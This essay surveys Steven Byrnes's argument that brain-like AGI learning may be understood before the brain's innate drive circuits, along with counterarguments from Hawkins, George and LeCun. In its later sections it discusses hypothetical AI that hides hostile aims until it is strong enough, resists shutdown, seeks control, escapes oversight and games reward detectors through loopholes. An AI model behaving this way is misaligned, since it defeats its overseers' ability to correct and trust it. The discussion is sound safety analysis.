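# Reverse-engineering cortical learning before understanding the brain's innate drive circuits

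## Two kinds of brain machinery: learning and innate drives

Reverse-engineering the brain means understanding its procedures well enough to write them as software. This requires explaining how people learn, including how a newborn who knows nothing of chairs, grammar or money ends up with a working model of all of them. It also requires explaining innate drives, such as pain, hunger and the comfort of company. These genetically specified sources of reward and aversion make people care about only some of what they learn. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, argues that learning and innate drives belong largely to different parts of the brain.

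### Where the parts lie

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. NINDS's *Know Your Brain* (2025), a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, compares its thickness to a stack of two or three dimes and says most of the brain's information processing happens there. Different areas handle sight, hearing, touch, movement, speech and planning. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep beneath the cortex in each hemisphere that help to start and coordinate movements. The striatum is their largest part and receives most of the signals the cortex sends them. Neuroscientists think it also helps an animal learn which actions lead to rewards.

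The hypothalamus sits near the base of the brain and is about the size of a pearl. It regulates hunger, body temperature, sleep and hormones, and NINDS describes it as an important emotional centre. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps the heart and lungs going and runs many reflexes. The hippocampus is involved in memory, and the amygdala in fear and other emotional learning. The cerebellum, the wrinkled ball at the back of the brain, coordinates movement.

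### Rewards, models and plans

Much of the vocabulary for motivation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. For example, a program might move a simulated mouse around a maze. The program is the agent. Its reward function is a short rule that gives plus one when the mouse reaches the cheese, minus one when it steps on an electrified tile, and zero otherwise. The mouse wanders at first, while the program learns a model of the maze (left at the second junction leads to the tile) and estimates how much reward to expect from each square. If a reward that comes one step later counts for nine-tenths as much, the square next to the cheese is eventually worth 1, the square before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. A plan is a route that the program tries out in its model before the mouse moves, and chooses because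 it has the highest expected reward.

The learning code contains nothing about cheese, so the same code will produce a mouse that heads for the exit if the reward function is changed to reward reaching the exit. Similarly, Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* (2026) that one learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the rewards and data that programmers give it.

In an animal, innate drives do the job of the reward function. A wish to get out of debt isn't innate, since it takes concepts of money, lenders and next month. Debt comes to seem bad because a person's model connects it with things that feel bad without any learning, perhaps hunger or other people's contempt, much as a square some way from the cheese has a value of 0.81 because it leads to the cheese. Byrnes describes explicit goals of this kind as the joint product of innate drives and learned content. He also warns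 against expecting one innate circuit per English word. An innate drive behind altruism, for example, would be some circuit that makes helping feel good some of the time.

Byrnes makes a stronger claim in the book-length preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*: every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. Part of his argument is a regress. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears and you keep asking why, the answers either reach something you already find motivating or fail to motivate you. This shows that the chain of reasons must end somewhere, but it doesn't show on its own that the chain ends in something genetic, because it might end in habit or upbringing. Byrnes has to reply that habits form only because rewards once favoured them, and that reply depends on his whole account of the brain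 being right.

### Learning from scratch

The account divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), Byrnes defines this as starting out with outputs that help the animal no more often than chance, and becoming useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that begins with random connection strengths fits the definition, as does an empty flash drive. He thinks the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum fit it too, and calls them the learning subsystem. He calls the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It runs genetically specified logic, works from birth, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.

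He estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume (cortex and striatum about 80, cerebellum about 10) and the steering subsystem less than 10. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an independent measurement of 117.7 grams for everything in the human brain outside the cortex and cerebellum. That is a little under 9 per cent of a three-pound brain, and it includes the striatum. The measurement fits his estimate of the sizes, but mass can't show whether tissue learns.

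Under this definition, genes can still determine the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes writes that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still qualify, although he doubts that the real cortex is like that. Learning from scratch is also different from learning from one's surroundings. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one at birth but has no instructions for singing. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and ends up with a song that people would call instinctive.

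The steering subsystem can also change with experience in small ways. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it wins several fights in a row. This requires something like a single adjustable number, whereas a learning algorithm may have millions.

Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to what programmers call "business logic", the parts of a program that spell out the requirements of one particular trade. His example is tax software that attaches a certain form whenever the state is California or Texas. Nobody could derive that rule from a general principle, so somebody had to write it in. The genome's equivalents include "when cold, get goosebumps" and a longer routine for an underfed animal: produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. On this view, squirrels and people can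 have broadly similar learning machinery and still turn out very differently, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards something like social standing. Adam Marblestone, who supports the theory, adds in the magazine *Asterisk* that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where one would expect to find so many special-purpose rules.

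### Two ways of seeing

Vision is the standard example of why an animal might need both subsystems. A mouse has to run from the first hawk it meets. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner, then showed them a black disc that grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second. The mice reacted the first time they saw it. Most ran to the shelter, three of the ten before the disc had finished growing, and the rest froze. The same disc shown from below the floor had no effect, and no mouse fled within a second when shown a white disc or one that darkened without growing.

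The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem), seems to produce these reactions. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to two groups of neurons there, which feed separate pathways. Experience can still modify these reactions. For example, *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) describes how experimenters can prevent them by starting with a very faint disc and gradually raising the contrast.

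Byrnes argues that the visual cortex couldn't do this job if it learns from scratch. Some of its neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which ones, so it can't wire them to the circuit for running away. A separate detector in the brainstem avoids this problem, and the visual cortex can then specialise in patterns too particular for any genome to list, such as the look of one individual tree.

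The example is less secure in primates. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) recorded from the superior colliculus of two adult macaques while temporarily silencing the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Visual responses in the colliculus fell by 98 per cent, from about 43 spikes a second to under 1. The loss was no smaller for looming patterns than for still images, although the region still fired normally for eye movements. Responses also nearly vanished when the team silenced the patch of visual cortex that covered the whole image. The superior colliculus of an adult monkey therefore apparently gets most of its visual signals through the cortex, which is a difficulty for a theory that gives the steering subsystem its own visual input. That independence matters most to the theory in newborns,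 whose cortex has learned very little, and Katz and colleagues did not test newborns. *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity* (2026) notes that researchers know much less about these circuits in humans than in rodents.

### The triune brain, and the state of the evidence

Byrnes concedes that this picture resembles the "lizard brain" of the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan developed and popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory divides the brain into a reptilian core (brainstem and basal ganglia), a limbic system wrapped around it (amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus), and a neocortex, supposedly the home of intelligence and the last layer to evolve. The evolutionary account is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

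Byrnes groups parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch rather than by age, so his division cuts across MacLean's layers. He puts the striatum, which MacLean placed in the reptilian core, in the learning subsystem, and he separates the hypothalamus from the hippocampus and amygdala, which MacLean put in the same layer. Both of Byrnes's subsystems are ancient, and even fruit flies send smells to two places, a "mushroom body" that learns and a "lateral horn" that he treats as part of the fly's steering subsystem.

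The proportions have changed over time. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 45 per cent of a crocodile's, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning subsystem. But the figures would be the same if the cortex were full of evolved special-purpose modules, so they are weak evidence that it learns from scratch.

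Newborns provide a more direct test of whether the cortex starts out useless. If it does, anything useful a baby does at birth must come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. He admits that the infant literature is hard to interpret. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue or simply stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music.

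He also considers granule cells important evidence. These tiny neurons, some 50 billion of them in the cerebellum alone, appear to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. If the mixing really is random, the neurons downstream have to learn how to use the result.

This division is still a hypothesis. Byrnes thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorists Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would probably accept most of it. He thinks the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum would probably reject it, because they believe the cortex comes with evolved, specialised content. He suspects most neuroscientists have never considered the question in those terms. Marblestone, though enthusiastic about the theory in *Asterisk*, calls it "far from validated in its details" and expects that testing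 it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the same broad principles of learning and motivation as the human brain, whether engineers copy those principles from neuroscience or discover them independently. It does not require simulating individual neurons or copying a particular person. Byrnes has in mind a system that keeps learning as it runs, builds a model of the world, plans with that model and pursues rewards, like the maze program but on a vastly larger scale. According to Marblestone, Byrnes doesn't expect large language models to reach general intelligence, but the definition doesn't depend on that forecast.

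Such a machine would need some kind of steering subsystem as well as a learning subsystem, and its programmers could put whatever they liked in the reward function. To include something like human compassion, they would first have to know how the brain produces it.

Researchers may understand cortical learning well enough to build a machine that learns the same way before they understand the innate drives behind compassion and fairness. If so, the machine's programmers will have to base its rewards on something other than those drives.

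## The view that the cortex will be understood first, and that this is dangerous

Byrnes thinks this order of discovery is likely, and that it would be dangerous. His writings contain an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can work out how the cortex learns mostly by theory, using data they already have.
2. The circuits behind innate drives are numerous and unlike one another, so researchers need detailed measurements of each.
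3. A machine that learns as the cortex does needs only a few innate drives to become generally capable, and compassion and fairness are not among them.
4. The people who build such machines will take the shortest route to a capable one.
5. Capable machines will therefore arrive before anyone knows how to write drives like compassion into them.

The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that a capable machine without such drives would be indifferent to people and resist their control. It further assumes that no other kind of AI will reach general intelligence first. Byrnes doubts that large language models will, though he admitted in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that their progress hadn't levelled off yet.

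### From a forum comment to a "race"

Byrnes made an early version of the argument in a forum exchange with a user who wanted to give brain reverse-engineering a higher priority, partly because it might lead to artificial empathy. Byrnes replied that if researchers learned the algorithm of the neocortex (which makes up most of the human cortex) before learning anything new about the hypothalamus and brainstem, they would know how to build an AGI with alien motives but still wouldn't know how to give it human-like empathy.

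By 2023 he was describing a race between two lines of research, one on the cortex and the brain's other large learning systems, and one on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wanted the hypothalamus and brainstem to be understood first, "ideally with a very long gap". He also hoped the cortical work would take a long time in any case, to give people more time to learn how to control an AGI's motives. He recognised that a delay would make it more likely that some unrelated kind of AI reached AGI first, but this did not sway him much either way.

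At the end of 2025 Byrnes wrote that his main worry hadn't changed since 2019, but he had become less confident in the remedy. He now suspected that human social instincts might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and can't overpower everyone else, and an AGI might meet none of those conditions.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) also adds "reward function design", the study of what a learning machine's rewards should be, to the research programmes he recommends. He rates it four stars out of five for priority, compared with five for reverse-engineering human social instincts, and hopes the two will inform each other. This weakens the original argument a little, because understanding the cortex first would do less harm if engineers could invent a good reward function without a full account of the hypothalamus.

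### Theory for the cortex, measurements for the drives

The claim that theory could be enough for the cortex depends on distinguishing between understanding the brain and understanding it well enough to build something similar. Byrnes calls the second "dramatically easier" in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022), and compares it to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a type of neural network often used to recognise images. An engineer can train one with a fairly short program without knowing what most of the millions of numbers inside the finished network do.

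Byrnes applies the same reasoning to brain maps. A complete wiring diagram of an adult's cortex would mostly show what that person had learned, and would give only indirect evidence of how the learning happened. Neuroscientists also already have a lot of cortical data. Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, and researchers have mapped the connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. He thinks more data of this kind would make little difference to the search for the learning algorithm.

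But all those papers haven't produced the algorithm yet, and Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how it works. The missing idea may be hard to find, or the papers may lack the measurements that would suggest it. His argument requires the first explanation to be mostly right and the learning procedure to be fairly simple. Whether the procedure is simple is a separate question, which the size of the genome and recent catalogues of brain cells can help to answer.

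Byrnes believes that the hypothalamus and brainstem, unlike the cortex, contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, so understanding the one for shivering would not help explain the one for parental care. Researchers have measured the hunger circuits in detail because of their relevance to obesity, but he thinks few have studied circuits with no link to a well-known disease. A wiring diagram would help much more here than in the cortex, because the genome specifies the wiring and the wiring determines what each circuit does. Researchers would still have to interpret the diagram and run further experiments.

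### Three categories of drive

A builder with the cortical algorithm would still need to supply some rewards. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories.

Category A contains whatever a machine needs to become generally intelligent. Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity. A machine that knows nothing needs an innate drive to look for new information, though it may no longer need one once it has learned that information helps with goals such as designing a better solar cell. Curiosity may not be enough, since a purely curious machine might spend forever studying the patterns in clouds, so Byrnes suspects that the machine also needs a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology. He cites evidence that the human brainstem forces a baby's attention towards faces and speech.

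The rest of the human steering subsystem goes into category B. It includes hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders, along with the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of justice.

Category C covers any drive that humans don't have but a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to predict share prices. A drive to do whatever one's supervisor wants also belongs here, although nobody knows how to write it. Byrnes thinks some category C drives might be very good for safety, if anyone could find them.

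The ordering argument depends on the social instincts being in category B, not category A. Byrnes's main evidence is people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood language, science and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they could, he argues, everyone would call it AGI. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM also have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ greatly from one another's. SM has no amygdala and mostly lacks negative social emotions.

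This is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require the usual set of social instincts, but weaker evidence that a mind could do without any. Byrnes says the sociopaths he knew had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. Everyone on his list also presumably grew up among people who talked to them. The boundary between A and B is blurred too, because a drive to attend to faces and voices is already somewhat social. But his argument requires only that a machine can attend closely to people without caring what happens to them.

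He also has to show that compassion doesn't simply come with intelligence. His example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games. If programmers always set its reward to zero, he writes, it will produce random moves forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice". The example shows that this type of algorithm needs some reward before it pursues anything. It doesn't show what a far more capable learner would come to want if its rewards were curiosity and an interest in people.

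### What builders would choose

Byrnes expects builders to use categories A and C and to leave out B. A working system needs the category A drives, and category C drives are easy to think of and write. He would bet that any machine-learning researcher who had to build an AI to increase a bank balance would write a reward function that refers to the balance. Such a reward would work well for a while, and results that impress colleagues lead to publications, jobs and grants. Category B drives lack these advantages, because nobody knows how the brain implements them and a machine can be capable without them.

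Ordinary debugging makes it easier to put the problem off. When a system misbehaves, its programmers can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working until a system can plan well enough to anticipate being shut down. Until then, demonstrations can become more impressive and profits can grow even if nobody makes progress on compassion. He expects researchers to rush to understand category B drives only once they have AGIs running. They would then have an unknown amount of time before somebody built one that escaped control, and he thinks they might not finish.

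All of this is a forecast based on how researchers behave now. A funder could make it less likely to come true by paying for work on category B drives in advance.

### How soon

Byrnes divides the time until brain-like AGI into three parts. He thinks researchers could plausibly work out the learning subsystem within a decade or two, though it might take longer. Building a good enough set of category A drives might take a competent researcher only a couple of tries, or it might be extremely hard. He expects the remaining engineering, such as writing fast code, fixing it and training the system, to add only a couple of years.

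When he has to give a figure, he says he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI (a version that far exceeds human ability) between 5 and 25 years from January 2026, or between 2031 and 2051. He is very unsure of this revised estimate and adds that it might take fewer than 5 years or more than 25.

*Two subsystems* has no matching forecast for the social instincts, which the argument needs because it depends on the gap between two dates. Suppose researchers understand cortical learning in 2036, then spend one year on category A drives and two on engineering, so that capable machines arrive in 2039. If neuroscientists can explain compassion in enough detail to program it only by 2045, they are six years late, but 2038 would be just in time, even though the cortex was still understood first. Understanding the cortex first therefore causes the problem only if its lead is longer than the time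 builders need to turn the algorithm into a working machine. Byrnes thinks that time could be short, so on his numbers even a lead of three or four years could be too long.

### Who studies the reward function

Byrnes expects the cortex to be understood first partly because he thinks almost all the relevant talent is working on it. In 2023 he estimated that nearly 100 per cent of the best brain researchers with "a knack for AI and algorithms" were studying the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. In his view, they seemed to care about the hypothalamus and brainstem only in the tiny areas that send teaching signals directly to the learning systems. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that "approximately nobody in NeuroAI" (the overlap of neuroscience and AI) cares about the reward function itself. In the example of the mouse in the maze, these researchers study how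 the program learns from getting plus one for cheese, while Byrnes wants to know what determines which outcomes earn a plus one in a brain.

He sees the same imbalance in AI. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He names David Silver, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins as prominent researchers who have at least proposed something about rewards or their equivalent, but he considers all of their proposals cursory and flawed. He says most of the field hasn't proposed anything on the subject.

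These are Byrnes's impressions, and he gives no count of papers, grants or laboratories to support them. Such a count would first require deciding who has a knack for algorithms. His impressions apply to theorists, not to neuroscience as a whole. He points out that experimenters have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability, but he complains that very few people who can build models are using such data to explain how the brain calculates its rewards.

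### The money behind brain-inspired AI

Recent funding is consistent with his impression. In December 2025 Astera, a research institute, committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces and objects (Astera, 2025). Her team aims to learn how the brain builds its internal model of the world, partly as a basis for new kinds of AI.

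Two months later the institute hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its AGI research. George had helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) put the institute's commitment at more than $1 billion over the coming decade. He did not say whether this includes the $600 million for Tsao's programme.

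The research problems listed on Astera's *Neuro-AI* page are close to what Byrnes would predict. They include how an agent keeps learning as its surroundings change, how planning arises, how to learn models of the world, and what engineers can learn from the structure of the neocortex. One problem is about how an agent links rare rewards to the actions that earned them, but none is about where the rewards should come from. The list only gives examples, so someone at Astera may still be working on that question.

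Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera, which has supported his work since August 2022. Astera also funds large programmes on brain-like learning, and Byrnes warns against finishing that work before the brain's innate drive circuits are understood. He therefore has a financial tie to one side of the race he describes, although his published argument runs against his funder's apparent priorities.

McCaleb presents safety as a reason for the programme. He hopes that systems based on biological intelligence will be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". If Byrnes is right about the brain, this could come true without making the systems safe, because a machine with a human-like cortex might divide the world into the same objects and concepts as a person but have completely different goals.

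Private investors have also put money into the area. Thomas Reardon, who had led work on a wristband at Meta, was seeking funds for a start-up called Flourish in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). By June, Flourish had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) cites a *Wired* report that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. Other investors included Lux Capital and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company.

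Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) describes the company as reverse-engineering real neurons, but Flourish's main selling point is energy efficiency. Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it wants to build models that need far less power than today's. It could do that without discovering how the cortex learns, so the $500 million is weaker evidence for Byrnes's forecast than Astera's spending is.

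### Whether AI speeds up theory more than experiments

AI research tools could lengthen the time between understanding the cortex and understanding the innate drive circuits if they help theorists more than they help experimenters. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

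The scientists were describing their own work, and the team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The explanation for the bottleneck is still plausible. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also predicts that formal and theoretical fields may speed up more at first, and that other sciences will have to remove their testing bottlenecks to catch up.

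AI helps scientists with more than theory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and researchers who study the hypothalamus do this work too.

None of these works compares research on cortical learning with research on innate drives, so applying them to neuroscience is an inference. The argument is that someone who wants to build AGI can test a proposed learning algorithm on a computer, and if the program learns well, it is useful whether or not the cortex works the same way. AI systems could propose and test thousands of such programs without animal experiments. A proposed circuit for compassion is much harder to check. Researchers have to find the cells, record from them, switch them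 on and off, and see what the animal does, and AI can't yet do much of this work.

The inference is weaker if the cortical work also depends on laboratory experiments, as Astera's plans suggest some of it does. Tsao's programme will begin with large-scale recordings of brain activity during many kinds of experience and behaviour. Her team will then test its theory by stimulating neurons in patterns that should create or change what the brain represents. If George's engineers need those results, they will have to wait for experiments too.

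## The views that the order does not matter

Some people who accept much of Byrnes's picture of the brain see no danger in understanding the cortex first. Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex learns, and both are still looking for its learning algorithm, which Byrnes would like researchers to find last. Byrnes says Hawkins's writings helped lead him to his own theory.

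### Hawkins: a map has no goals

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map. *Two subsystems* quotes his book *A Thousand Brains*, which says that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". A traveller can use a map to find water and an army can use it to find a town to burn, but neither goal comes from the map. Hawkins thinks that greed, aggression and the urge to dominate come from what he calls the old brain, which he isn't copying.

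Hawkins made the same case in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. He sees no risk in the modelling system itself and thinks the idea that it would run out of control is nonsense. He also said that giving the machine its tasks and goals is a separate job that somebody has to do, and that it needs care.

In the book, Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safeguards, much as his car brakes by itself when he is about to hit something. He thinks a machine could pursue a harmful goal unstoppably only if it obeyed its first instruction but ignored all later ones, and also controlled enough of the world's resources to keep people from intervening. He considers both conditions unlikely.

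Byrnes agrees that goals are separate from the model of the world, but he replies in *Two subsystems* that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". Hawkins himself wants robots that can build a settlement on Mars, and remarks that nobody would want to find them lying in the sun all day. Such robots need something that does what the old brain does.

Hawkins illustrates that job with a hungry animal. Its neocortex remembers two places with food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the thought of tigers and blocks the plan to cross the field. Byrnes asks what engineers would write to replace the old brain in the robot on Mars. Suppose the robot needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robot doesn't have. Something must reward thoughts about finding lubricant, but a simple hand-written judge can't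 recognize what lubricant is. Byrnes thinks brains handle this by passing value backwards from the final goal, as the program in the maze does.

A programmer must still specify the final goal in code. The values passed backwards can also diverge from the drives that produced them. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. If a person can plan to overrule his evolved drives, engineers can't assume that a machine will follow the drives they wrote.

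Hawkins could answer that people should leave the goals out and use the machine only as a tool. Byrnes was drawn to this idea for a month or two and then gave it up. He came to believe that rewards guide thinking as well as action, and that people learn to break a hard problem into parts, or to abandon a dead end, because doing so has worked before. He also doubted that the public would settle for a tool when it could have robots. The first reason now looks weaker, because large language models have become very capable and, as Byrnes himself says, get most of their ability from imitating human text. The second looks stronger, because developers have since trained the same models with rewards and used them as agents.

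Hawkins and Byrnes's underlying disagreement is about where good motives come from. In a late chapter, Hawkins describes "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, as trapped in a body largely controlled by an ignorant old brain, and hopes that intelligence can imagine a better future. Byrnes points out that a model with no goals wouldn't hope for anything. He thinks the wish for a better future comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, just as hunger does. If he is right, leaving out the old brain removes the source of both kindness and greed.

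Hawkins's argument therefore supports only the narrow claim that a cortical model with nothing attached to it is harmless. It doesn't settle whether the order matters, because other people will attach rewards to the model. His team has released its learning software, Monty, under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Monty is at an early stage. It can learn an object from 14 views and recognise it from new angles, but it couldn't yet manipulate anything when Hawkins and his colleague Viviane Clay gave the interview.

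### George: problems will show themselves in time

George's case rests on the pace of development. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'*, George (2016) predicted that human-level AI would arrive slowly, through steps that are each useful and profitable, so developers would share and celebrate them in public. He also argued that common sense has to come before general intelligence. He thought it very unlikely that a robot asked to mop up a spill could be clever enough to dry out the oceans, as films imagine, without understanding why that would be a problem.

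George returned to the subject in May 2024, in The Trajectory's podcast episode *Dileep George* (2024), subtitled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". According to Byrnes, who wrote a long reply, George said several times that people will notice and adapt to any problems AI causes as it gradually develops.

Since George joined Astera, his public case for brain-like AI has focused more on its benefits. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article reposted by QOSHE, reports that he hopes for designs that are more efficient, transparent and controllable than today's. That is the magazine's paraphrase, and its direct quotes from him are about why philanthropy suits this research better than start-up funding. Astera's own position is closer to the 2024 one. In *AI Safety*, the institute says it continually assesses potential harms as its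 research advances and considers the possible consequences of releasing code or results. The Forbes article also reports that Astera's co-founder, Jed McCaleb, named motivation as one of the things today's models still lack, so Astera may eventually have to decide what motivates its systems.

Byrnes answers the common-sense argument by distinguishing between understanding why people would object to something and caring that they object. He answers the argument from gradual progress with the example of George. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI, but few AI researchers or neuroscientists follow his papers, and no politicians do. Byrnes expects this to continue until brain-like systems do something that existing AI can't. People would then have only until the systems become dangerous to notice problems, which he thinks could be a couple of years or even no time at all. Better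 language models may shorten this period further, because a new kind of system now has to do much more before it impresses anyone.

George might answer that a human-like learner would take years to grow up, as a child does. Byrnes guesses it would take months, since a machine could read and practise in simulation at perhaps ten or a hundred times human speed. Ten copies could also each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned. The data centres, chips and software that companies built for other kinds of AI would be ready to run such a learner. Byrnes's best guess is that the world's existing chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of human-speed AGIs as soon as anyone had the algorithm.

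He also doubts that the early problems would reveal the later ones. People who plan a coup usually stay loyal until they expect to win, and a capable machine with hostile aims would have the same reason to behave well. George said in an earlier interview that he wasn't too worried about AI wanting to kill everyone, partly because a machine that can be copied has no deadline and could wait. Being able to wait makes an early attack less likely, but it also makes it easier for a machine to hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.

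On keeping AI a tool, Byrnes asks whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. One person who lets AGIs run things could start 100,000 businesses at once, and competitors would feel pressure to do the same, even if they would prefer to stay in charge and ask AGIs for advice.

Byrnes argues persuasively that gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough warning, but he doesn't show that the warning will be short, and his figure of a couple of years is a guess. George's view and Byrnes's arithmetic about the two dates also depend on the length of the warning, meaning the time between the first impressive brain-like systems and the first dangerous ones. If that is ten years, researchers could study social drives by testing their ideas on working machines, and understanding the cortex first would do little harm. They probably couldn't do that work in one year.

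### LeCun: build safe objectives in

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks engineers can write safe objectives themselves. If they can, it hardly matters when neuroscientists explain compassion. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine with a model of the world, a component that proposes sequences of actions, and a cost module that scores the results the model predicts. The machine carries out the sequence with the lowest cost.

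The cost module has two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is hard-wired, so training can't change it. Engineers would use it for basic drives, such as avoiding damage and seeking new situations. LeCun suggests it could also provide a basis for empathy, if the cost fell when the machine perceived joy in people nearby. The second part, the "critic", learns to predict the future intrinsic cost, so that the machine can judge a plan by its long-term results.

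This is close to Byrnes's own account of the brain, with the intrinsic cost in place of the steering subsystem. LeCun also has funding to pursue the idea. His new laboratory, AMI, has raised $1 billion to work on world models, according to QOSHE.

Byrnes accepts that the design has a place for good drives but says that the plan wouldn't work. To build the drive for joy, for example, engineers would need a joy detector, which they might train on recordings of faces and voices. The machine would then look for plans that make the detector respond, which could include helping people, drugging them, or playing videos of laughing children to its own camera. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that no principled line separates an ingenious solution from a loophole, since both satisfy the stated objective in a way its writer didn't expect. Engineers want the ingenuity,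 so they can't simply train the machine to avoid surprising plans.

Even if they add a rule against each trick they think of, a machine that invents new plans will keep producing situations unlike any its detector was trained on, and it will favour the ones the detector scores too highly. Byrnes notes that making learned systems reliable under those conditions is a long-standing unsolved problem in machine learning.

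Like Hawkins, LeCun also argues that a machine will resist being switched off only if somebody gives it the desire to. The standard objection is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Byrnes applies this to curiosity, arguing that a curious machine that expects its owners to run out of interesting problems has a reason to seek control over its surroundings, even though nobody programmed it to want power.

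Byrnes attributes the danger to preferences about how the world will be weeks or months ahead, not to every motive, because power gained now has time to help satisfy those preferences. A developer could try to build a machine without them, but he expects it to achieve little and to lose out to a rival's machine that has them.

These objections show only that nobody has yet written a safe objective of the kind LeCun has in mind. The research on reward function design that Byrnes now recommends might produce one. But the order of discovery would still matter, because somebody would have to find the safe objective before anyone built the capable learner.

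### Whether the learning algorithm would help with alignment

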